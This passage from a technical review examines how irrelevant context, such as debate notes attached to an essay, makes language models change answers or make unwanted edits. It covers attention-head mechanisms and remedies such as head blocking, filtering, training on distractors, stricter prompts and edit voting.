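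The evidence now favours a largely shared mechanism. Different searches selected different heads, but this is weak evidence for separate mechanisms because Niu and colleagues got quite different sets even when they repeated the search for one relation. The carry-over is stronger evidence for a shared mechanism because it measures what the heads do. Still, every test used a short factual statement followed by a question of the same form, so the mechanism may be shared only among prompts of this kind.

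Shared heads also seem safer to switch off. With no distractor present, switching off the combined set barely changed top-three accuracy on other facts, which was 84.1% compared with 82.9% for the unaltered model. Switching off the sets for single relations lowered it to 78.5% on average, and switching off the set for country capitals lowered it to 72.2%. With the country capitals set off, accuracy on the names of constellations fell from 85.6% to 41.7%. Switching off the combined set did lower top-ten accuracy from 66.9% to 61.0% in a test that included made-up labels the model had to learn from the prompt.

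Liu and Chu also found shared heads, those selected by at least 8 of their 16 single-relation searches. Switching off these heads, 2% to 4% of the total, roughly halved sentence-level entrainment across six models. Accuracy with a true but unneeded statement rose from 60.7% to 64.5%, still well below the 77.5% without one. Switching off the single-relation sets removed nearly all the entrainment but raised accuracy only to 62.1%, and it lowered accuracy without context by 6.8 points. Either the loss of accuracy has causes besides entrainment, or switching off so many heads does damage that cancels most of the benefit.

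### The Intrusion Pathway, stage by stage

Entrainment explains why a word from the context gains probability, but not why the right answer's logit sometimes falls. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Intrusion Pathway*, using prompts such as "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is". They traced the unneeded sentence through the computation in five small models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

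Early on, the MLPs add information associated with Germany at the word "Germany" and information associated with computers at the word "Computers". The unneeded sentence leaves the measured part of the information about Germany almost unchanged, so the model still has that information but now also has associations with computers.

Attention heads that Kukreja and colleagues call parroting heads then copy words from the unneeded sentence to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. To check this, the researchers replaced the content at one earlier position with that of a different word, while keeping the heads' attention to that position the same. The heads' output shifted towards the new word. The heads kept 7% to 26% of their copying effect after the researchers removed the repeated cue that induction relies on.

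Other attention heads, called relational readers, attend to text that could answer the question. They attend little to the unneeded sentence. Unrelated text gets about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer stated in the context. This selectivity evidently isn't enough to keep the unneeded sentence from changing the answer.

Next, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head in the middle third of the model, at the last position, with its output from a run without the unneeded sentence. In four of the models, this restored 41% to 90% of the logit that the right answer had lost. But it also removed 45% to 87% of the context's benefit when the context contained the answer, so the replacement does not selectively remove the harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, a short irrelevant sentence raised the right answer's logit, and the replacement did not help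 when the sentence was long.

Kukreja and colleagues looked for individual attention heads that both attended to the unneeded text and contributed less to the right answer when that text was present. They call these intrusion heads, and most are in the last third of the model. The part of the heads' output that came from the unneeded sentence promoted words like "Computers" and had almost no effect on "Berlin", the right answer. Support for "Berlin" fell because the part that came from the question contributed less to it.

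The way attention works makes this easier to understand. A head's attention shares add up to 1, so attention to the unneeded sentence has to come from somewhere else, just as it does when many documents compete. If a head's output $o$ consists of a part $P$ from the unneeded text and a part $U$ from everything else, and the text receives a share $a$ of the attention, then blocking access to the text changes the output to

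$$o_{\text{blocked}} = \frac{U}{1 - a}.$$

If the unneeded text had 20% of the attention, blocking it removes $P$ and multiplies $U$ by 1.25.

### Blocking ten heads

Kukreja and colleagues used this blocking as a remedy. In four models, they chose about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, and blocked their attention from the last position to the context. They left out heads that are important for retrieving useful information. They then tested the same heads on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM-DC and GSM-IC, and two sets of questions about supplied passages, HotpotQA and PubMedQA. The table gives the share of the lost accuracy that each intervention recovered.

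| Task | About ten heads blocked | Top twenty heads blocked | State copied from a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Blocking the top twenty heads did worse because they included some that the model also uses to read helpful context. The 57% average for blocking ten heads may be slightly too high, because an appendix comparing the interventions on the same PubMedQA conditions gives 45.3% for that task instead of 63.3%. Using the lower figure would reduce the average to about 52%.

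Individual results also differ widely from the averages. With eight unneeded paragraphs, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 68% to 18%, and blocking the heads raised it to 47%. With four paragraphs, accuracy fell to 44%, and blocking the heads made no difference. Pythia-6.9B did slightly better on PubMedQA with one extra abstract, and blocking the heads then lowered its accuracy from 66% to 57%.

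The 97.6% recovery comes from copying the state at the last position from a run without the unneeded text. This is less impressive than it sounds, because in Llama-3.1-8B the copying takes place at layer 30 of 32, when that run has nearly finished computing its next token. The method also requires a prompt without the unneeded text, and anyone who has such a prompt can use it directly.

The controls support the claim that these particular heads matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, short irrelevant sentences lowered the right answer's logit. Kukreja and colleagues restored 24% of that loss by replacing the outputs of the top twenty intrusion heads with outputs from a clean run. Doing the same with random heads restored 2%, and with heads matched by layer, intrusion score or attention, 2% to 7%. The test failed for short sentences in Qwen2.5-7B, where the unneeded text had not lowered the logit.

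None of the top 20 intrusion heads was among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues published for country capitals. This is only weak evidence that the two groups are separate, because two unrelated sets of these sizes would have no heads in common about half the time. Their locations are stronger evidence, since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the model, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

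When the context contained only a helpful statement, blocking twenty intrusion heads lowered the right answer's probability by a relative 1% to 2% or so, while blocking heads that specialise in retrieval lowered it by 7% to 17%. But in another comparison, using Llama-3.1-8B, blocking 17 intrusion heads lowered the right answer's logit with helpful context (by 0.06) about as much as it raised it with irrelevant context (by 0.05 to 0.07). In Qwen2.5-7B, blocking intrusion heads lowered the logit in both cases.

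Real prompts often mix helpful and unneeded material. When Kukreja and colleagues tested such prompts, blocking a set of intrusion heads from the whole context made the right answer less probable in three of the five models. The method can't identify which material is relevant, so a person has to specify which part to block.

It is also unclear why the remedy works as well as it does. On the original one-word task, short irrelevant sentences lowered the right answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by about 1.5, and long ones lowered it by about 1.9. Blocking ten heads raised it by only 0.009 for the short sentences and 0.015 for the long ones. The mechanism found with "Berlin" therefore seems to explain little of the improvement on HotpotQA. Small changes may accumulate over a longer answer, or the blocking may help in a way that does not show up in the one-word task.

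### From a capital city to an essay

Applying these experiments to an edited essay requires an inference. Most of the models have 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the larger ones were mostly used to measure entrainment, not to locate the attention heads behind it. Many are base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions as chatbots are. No prompt contained an instruction like "change nothing else", which a better-trained model might obey despite a strong tendency to copy.

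A grammar correction also differs from a question with a missing word. The essay is in the context along with the notes, so entrainment should favour the student's own words too. At most positions the next word of the essay is nearly certain, so a thirtyfold boost to an improbable word would not change the output. The notes are more likely to affect the few places where the model is already rewording a sentence or could add one. This would fit the results for student essays, where models that normally reworded the text made larger changes when they also had an expert's feedback. But models that followed the feedback as an instruction would also make larger changes.

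An experimenter could test how much repeated words matter by giving a model the student's essay twice, once with the debate notes in English and once with the same notes in French, using the grammar-only instruction each time. The French notes contain the same objections but few of the same tokens. If the point about insurance appears in the English essay about equally often in both cases, token-level entrainment can't be the main explanation. If it appears much less often with the French notes, repeated words probably matter, provided the model understands French well enough to use the notes when asked.

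Testing the heads themselves requires an open model that sometimes adds material from the notes. The experimenter could block the shared entrainment heads from attending to the notes while the model writes, then do the same with the intrusion heads and with random heads from the same layers. If the entrainment or intrusion heads carry the unwanted material, blocking them should reduce the number of imported points much more than blocking random heads. The model should still correct "nobody know". It should also still be able to use the notes when the student asks for a reply to the strongest objections, which the experimenter would have to check by repeating the test with that request and the same heads blocked.

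## Does training cause the habit, and what reduces it?

Training probably contributes to over-reliance on context. Models trained on questions with relevant documents attached depend on documents more, and mixing in irrelevant documents makes them depend on documents less. But these experiments use questions with right answers, so they do not show whether any kind of training makes a model carry debate notes into an essay. Several remedies reduce unwanted changes, but most have a similar drawback. A model that ignores more of its context also misses information it needs, and a more cautious editor leaves more errors in place.

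### Preference training and text that pleases most people

Companies usually build a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to instructions. In preference training, it learns to produce answers that people, or models used in their place, rate above the alternatives.

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that preference training could explain why models change the meaning of essays. They argue that it rewards what people in general respond well to and does not teach a model what a particular writer wants, so nothing in it rewards preserving that writer's meaning. It might favour text that most readers find convincing, which could explain why the models added both emotional and analytical language. The researchers did not test this explanation.

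Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) provide some indirect support in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to edit rude, insincere or unclear arguments, and three evaluators compared the overall quality of four revised versions of each of 100 arguments. The version after 11 rounds of editing came first in 82% of cases, though it differed much more from the original than the version after one round. If raters like these supplied the preferences, training would reward the larger change. But the arguments all needed substantial improvement, and the evaluators had not written them. A student judging a grammar correction of their own essay might prefer the smaller change.

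Preference training cannot be the whole explanation. In Liu and Chu's tests, unneeded statements reduced accuracy more in base models, which have had no preference training, than in the instruction-tuned versions. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) attributes over-correction to earlier stages, in which a model learns to produce probable text and then to follow instructions flexibly. According to the paper, a model trained this way tends to write more fluently than a minimal correction requires.

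Preference training can also teach a model to make fewer unneeded edits. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) tested a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on preferences between individual edits. In a standard test, about 76% of its edits matched the reference corrections, compared with 52% to 58% for three models without such training, and it found about as many of the errors as they did. The models differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the effect of preference training depends on which edits the raters prefer.

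In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) measured context use after each stage of training. Most of their tests gave a model a passage that contradicted its existing knowledge, and they counted an answer as correct if it followed the passage. During supervised fine-tuning, the models became more likely to follow passages that were short, fluent and worded like the question. Preference training removed these tendencies in Llama-3.2-1B but strengthened the tendency to follow passages worded like the question in Llama-3.1-8B.

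The researchers attribute the difference to the preference data. In the larger model's data, the preferred responses shared clearly more words with the query than the rejected ones did. The gap was only about a quarter as large in the smaller model's data. The models also differ in size, so this association doesn't prove that the data caused the difference. The experiment doesn't measure over-reliance, because following the passage was the right behaviour. Still, debate notes share a lot of vocabulary with an essay on the same subject, so a model sensitive to this overlap might be more inclined to use them.

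### Examples in which the context is always useful

When a training example includes a document, the answer usually needs it. A model could therefore do well in training by using any document it receives, without learning to judge whether it is needed.

In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) tested a version of this idea by fine-tuning five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, all, half or none of which were about the question's field. They then tested the models on new questions with documents that supported the right answer, documents that supported a wrong one, or no documents.

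Making the training documents more relevant raised accuracy when the test documents supported the right answer, but lowered it when the test documents were missing or misleading. Every version used the same number of documents, so the difference came from their relevance, not the amount of text.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also explain why this could happen. Let $W$ be the model's weights, $\tau$ the task it has to learn, and $\mathcal{R}_k$ its expected error with a context of size $k$. The least information about the task that the weights must hold to keep the error at or below $\rho$ is

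$$\mathcal{I}_k(\rho) = \inf I(W; \tau) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathcal{R}_k \le \rho.$$

This minimum cannot rise as the context grows, because a model could always ignore the extra part and answer as before. It can fall if the extra part contains useful information. The proof shows that a model may need to learn less when the context supplies more, but not that training will make it learn less. The fine-tuning results suggest that it often does. The researchers also found that informative context shifts training updates from the MLPs, which supply much of a model's stored knowledge, towards the attention components that read the context.

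The experiment is an imperfect test of over-reliance, because its misleading documents create a knowledge conflict and its test with no documents measures what the model failed to learn rather than how an extra document affects it. The most relevant result is that models trained with eight documents from other fields, which had practised answering despite text they didn't need, were harder to mislead.

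A lack of training on irrelevant text explains some of that text's effects better than others. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) examines how reasoning models tend to write shorter reasoning when irrelevant text surrounds a mathematics problem. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples with up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, its reasoning returned to nearly its normal length, even with 32,000 tokens of it. The model still performed worse than it did without the irrelevant text.

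Models can sometimes learn to resist distraction without training on irrelevant text. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), continued pre-training on reasoning problems with no irrelevant text made models fairly robust to distraction. Fine-tuning on the same problems with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, was much less effective.

### Rewards for staying close to the documents

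Developers also train models to base their answers on supplied documents so that they invent fewer facts. This could teach a model that a good answer always draws on the documents. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) describes one such method, CINGS, which keeps only training examples with relevant context, so the model gets no practice at ignoring a document.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because CINGS is meant to improve how models use documents that a task needs. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, rewarding one for agreeing with the documents and the other for answering correctly. Both would then correct the student's essay with the debate notes attached. If the first copy added more points from the notes, the reward for agreement would be the likely cause.

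Training a model to ignore irrelevant passages need not conflict with training it to follow relevant ones. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for improving context use, includes a form of fine-tuning that does both. Some examples pair a question the model already answers correctly with an irrelevant passage and train the model to keep its answer. Others include a relevant passage that contradicts the model's answer and train it to follow the passage.

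### When supplied facts displace what a model knows

Models can fail to use what they know when their context seems to cover the question but lacks the answer. Pham and Tran tested this in *Don't Pick a Winner* (October 2026) with GRACE, a set of questions that come with facts from the Wikidata knowledge base. Each question has several versions of its context, including one where all the facts are right, one where a fact needed for the answer is missing (which the researchers call broken), and one where the answer given is wrong.

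The table covers only questions that each model had answered correctly without context. The ordinary prompt explicitly allowed the models to use their own knowledge.

| Context | Model | Ordinary prompt | Pham and Tran's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed fact missing | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.2% | 79.1% |
| Needed fact missing | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.3% | 74.7% |
| Answer wrong | Qwen3.5-35B | 8.2% | 67.0% |
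| Answer wrong | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0% | 32.2% |

When the needed fact was missing, the models mostly failed by declining to answer. Qwen declined on 31.4% of questions and Llama on 26.0%. This is close to over-reliance as defined here, because the models could answer without the provided facts, and those facts did not contradict their answers. But some of the drop in accuracy may come from the change of prompt, because the researchers selected questions that the models got right under one prompt, and they would probably have missed a few under any other.

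Pham and Tran tried two simple repairs, and both failed. They first had the model check each supplied fact and deleted those it rejected. The checks were fairly accurate, but this worked no better than deleting facts at random, because the deletions also removed relations that the model needed to make sense of the question. They then kept all the facts and marked each with the model's confidence in it, which lowered scores by 1 to 4 points. Low confidence could mean either that a fact was false or that the model had never learned it, so the markings also cast doubt on correct facts.

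Their method leaves the supplied facts alone and adds the model's own knowledge in a separate step:

1. The model reads the question and facts and writes short notes on what it knows, without answering yet. It does this six times, and notes that recur are more likely to be true.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be right and turns the estimate into wording such as "I am confident" or "I believe".
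3. The model reads the facts and notes together and reports separately what the context says and what it knows.
4. A classifier estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right and gives the most probable one if its probability exceeds one half. Otherwise the system declines to answer.

The user can also tell the system how often its supplied answers tend to be right. If this share is $\pi$, and it was $\pi_0 = 0.25$ in training, the probability $P$ of an answer from the context becomes $P'$, where

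$$\frac{P'}{1-P'} = \frac{P}{1-P} \cdot \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

For example, an answer's $P$ rises from 0.6 to 0.82 if half of such contexts are right and falls to 0.33 if only a tenth are.

Pham and Tran argue that no fixed rule about trusting the context can work everywhere. Their score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen scored 70.5 when the context was right and −63.9 when it was wrong. Astute RAG, a method that relies more on the model's memory, scored 40.1 and −8.4. With these scores, the ordinary prompt is better only if more than about 65% of contexts are right.

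The new method scored 17.9 on wrong contexts with Qwen but lost about 6 points on right ones. It takes 5 to 6 seconds per question. It also needs a model that knows the subject. On questions about housing law, where Qwen was usually wrong without help, the method scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary prompt.

None of this applies directly to the essay, because the method decides which source to trust, not whether the task needs the source.

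### Filtering passages and training on irrelevant ones

*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) tested two early remedies for distracting search results. The first was a filter, for which the main model, Llama-2-13B, answered each question with and without the retrieved passage. A much smaller model then checked whether the passage supported the answer given with it. If it didn't, the system used the answer given without the passage.

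Random passages lowered the unfiltered model's scores by more than 10 points on average, and the filter prevented most of this loss. But it also rejected some useful passages. Yoran and colleagues examined cases of this and found that the filter had misjudged the passage in about half of them. In many of the others, the model had combined the passage with its own knowledge to reach a correct answer that the passage alone did not support.

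This filter could make an essay edit worse. If the model adds a sentence about no-fault insurance, the filter would approve it because the debate notes support it. The filter would be more useful in reverse, to flag any claim in the edited essay that the notes support but the original essay doesn't.

The second remedy was to fine-tune the model on a mixture of the top search result, a low-ranked result and a random passage, each equally likely. About 1,000 questions and a few hours of training were enough. When given random passages, the resulting model did about as well as one trained and tested without any passages. It also made better use of good passages. On Natural Questions, it scored 45.7% with the top search result, compared with at most 42.4% for the much larger Llama-2-70B without this training.

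Yoran and colleagues also trained a version only on top search results, which tests the idea that models learn to use whatever they receive. Mixed training beat it by 0.2 points with top results at test time and by 3.2 points with random passages. This supports the idea, although the effect is modest and top results are sometimes irrelevant too.

Here, training the model to ignore passages did not reduce its ability to use them, but it can with harder material. When Amiraz and colleagues trained a model on strong distractors, it did slightly worse on questions whose passages contained the answer. Training also requires access to the model's weights and suitable examples, which most users of commercial chatbots don't have.

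### Leaving out documents the task doesn't need

Withholding unneeded notes is the most reliable remedy, because a model cannot take a point from notes it never receives. In tests with extra documents, results improved when Laban and colleagues removed unneeded files and when Hu and colleagues removed irrelevant memories. Blocking selected attention heads from reading unneeded text has a similar aim, but it recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

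Deciding what to withhold can be difficult. For a grammar correction, the user can simply paste only the essay into a new conversation, but for a less specific request, the model may need the notes. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, withholding the expert's feedback apparently helped with grammar edits but not with general revisions.

Withholding a whole document is also safer than cutting parts from one that the task needs. Pham and Tran's failed deletions show that removing a doubtful fact can make the remaining facts harder to use.

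A writer who wants both corrections and comments on the argument can ask for them in two separate requests. The model first corrects the essay without seeing the notes, so they cannot affect the corrections. In a new conversation, it then reads the corrected essay with the notes and lists objections without editing.

### Setting limits in the prompt

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant material helped only somewhat in the tests by Shi and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues. Researchers have tested limits on editing more thoroughly, but without an extra document in the context. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, compared a plain request to fix grammatical and spelling errors with a prompt that demanded minimal edits and banned paraphrasing and changes of style. They scored the edits by precision $P$, the share of a model's edits that match the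 reference corrections, and recall $R$, the share of reference corrections that the model makes. The usual combined score gives more weight to precision:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25P + R}$$

The stricter prompt made all seven models more cautious, and their recall (the share of errors they found) fell by 6 to 22 points. Claude Opus 4.6's recall fell from 51.1% to 30.7% while its precision rose from 57.6% to 70.2%, so its combined score barely changed, from 56.2 to 55.8. The other six models' combined scores rose by 1.1 to 10.9 points. A student might accept a few missed errors to keep the argument intact, but Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than two-thirds of the errors under the stricter prompt.

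Adding worked examples recovered some of the lost recall for six of the models. A list of 25 permitted kinds of correction helped two of the strongest models and mostly hindered the others. Karpo and Chernodub then used Claude to refine the prompt for different families of models. With its refined prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.32 on a standard test, almost level with the best fine-tuned single model at 78.70. But in a separate test, Qwen3-8B's recall fell to 6.8% with the same prompt, leaving nearly all the errors uncorrected.

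Detailed guidance can also make a model perform worse. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) reports that performance fell when a prompt asked a model to avoid both unnecessary and insufficient changes and included an over-corrected and an under-corrected draft as guides.

Karpo and Chernodub unexpectedly found that models also edited less when they corrected many unrelated sentences in one prompt. The share of sentences that Qwen3-8B left untouched rose from 43.8% with one sentence per prompt to 80.7% with 120. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 33.8% to 50.5%. Precision increased and recall decreased, as with the stricter prompt. The researchers suspect that each sentence receives less attention, but did not test this.

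So more text in the context does not always lead to larger edits. The larger shift reported for essays with feedback is therefore a little less likely to have come from the added length alone. The comparison is imperfect because the model also had to correct the other sentences, but not the feedback.

### Voting on single edits

Grammatical errors usually have only a few reasonable corrections, while there are many ways to make a sentence more elegant. Goto and colleagues use this difference to remove unnecessary changes. A model corrects the same sentence eight times, with some randomness, and a program lists the individual edits in each version. If $E_i$ is the set of edits in version $i$, the final correction keeps only

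$$E_{\text{final}} = \Big\{ e : \sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathbf{1}[e \in E_i] \ge \tau \Big\},$$

which means the edits that appear in at least $\tau$ of the eight versions. The researchers choose $\tau$ for each model and kind of text using separate examples.

In one case, the original sentence contained "when the semester start". A single output from Llama-3.1-8B corrected the verb but also changed "travelling" to the American spelling and added irrelevant text at the end. With a threshold of seven votes, only the change from "start" to "starts" remained.

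The table compares a single output with the result of voting.

| Text | Model | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English with few errors | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 → 37.9 | 61.5 → 33.1 | 22.9 → 36.9 |
| English with few errors | Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 → 40.8 | 63.9 → 52.1 | 33.0 → 42.7 |
| English with more errors | Qwen3-8B | 54.8 → 73.8 | 62.9 → 53.7 | 56.3 → 68.7 |
| German with many errors | Qwen3-8B | 61.5 → 57.1 | 39.9 → 30.7 | 55.5 → 48.7 |

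Voting worked best on texts that needed few corrections and could make results worse on texts that needed many. It takes more computation because the model has to write eight versions, and the benefit levelled off at about that number. Voting also makes the result depend less on the exact wording of the prompt.

Goto and colleagues did not test voting with an extra document. Voting should remove edits that the model makes only sometimes. If notes lead a model to make a particular edit 40% of the time, and the versions are independent, that edit has less than a 1% chance of getting at least seven of eight votes. But an edit that the notes produce 95% of the time has a 94% chance. A long added sentence about insurance would probably fail anyway, because its wording would vary between versions. Deleting "yet" from the student's opening claim would pass more easily, because it involves no choice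 of wording.

### Rewarding human-like edits

People tend to make self-contained edits that preserve the meaning of a text, while models often scatter small changes that depend on one another. Ziegenbein and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely, to teach Llama-3.1-8B to edit more like a person. An edit counts as human-like only if the sentence keeps a similar meaning, remains fluent, and follows a pattern of additions and deletions typical of human editors. The total reward for a set of edits $E$ to an argument $a$ is

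$$R(a, E) = \alpha\, r_{\text{arg}}(a, E) + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{edit}}(E, a),$$

where $r_{\text{edit}}$ is the share of human-like edits, $r_{\text{arg}}$ measures how appropriate the argument becomes once those edits are applied, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

| Training | Human-like edits | Arguments made appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 54.3% | 40.4% |
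| Reward for appropriateness only | 31.6% | 89.8% |
| Full reward | 66.9% | 42.2% |

Training with the appropriateness reward alone, which encouraged free rewriting, fixed more than twice as many arguments as training with the full reward. Restraining the edits therefore made the model much less effective on this task. The gain in human-like edits may also be overstated, because the researchers measured it with the same classifiers that supplied the reward. Human evaluators rated the human-likeness of the edits at 4.42 before training and 4.46 after, on a five-point scale.

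Over 11 rounds of edits, the share of appropriate arguments rose by 24 percentage points, but similarity between the whole argument and the original fell by 0.24 on a scale where identical texts score 1. This happened even though each edit stayed close to the sentence it changed. A reward that checks one sentence at a time can miss such a gradual change.

These experiments also had no extra document, and their task required more than correcting grammar. The similarity check only compares a sentence before and after an edit, so a small concession taken from the debate notes might pass it. The edit format could help more. Each edit can stand alone, as with tools that replace one passage at a time, so the student could reject the concession and keep the corrected verbs.
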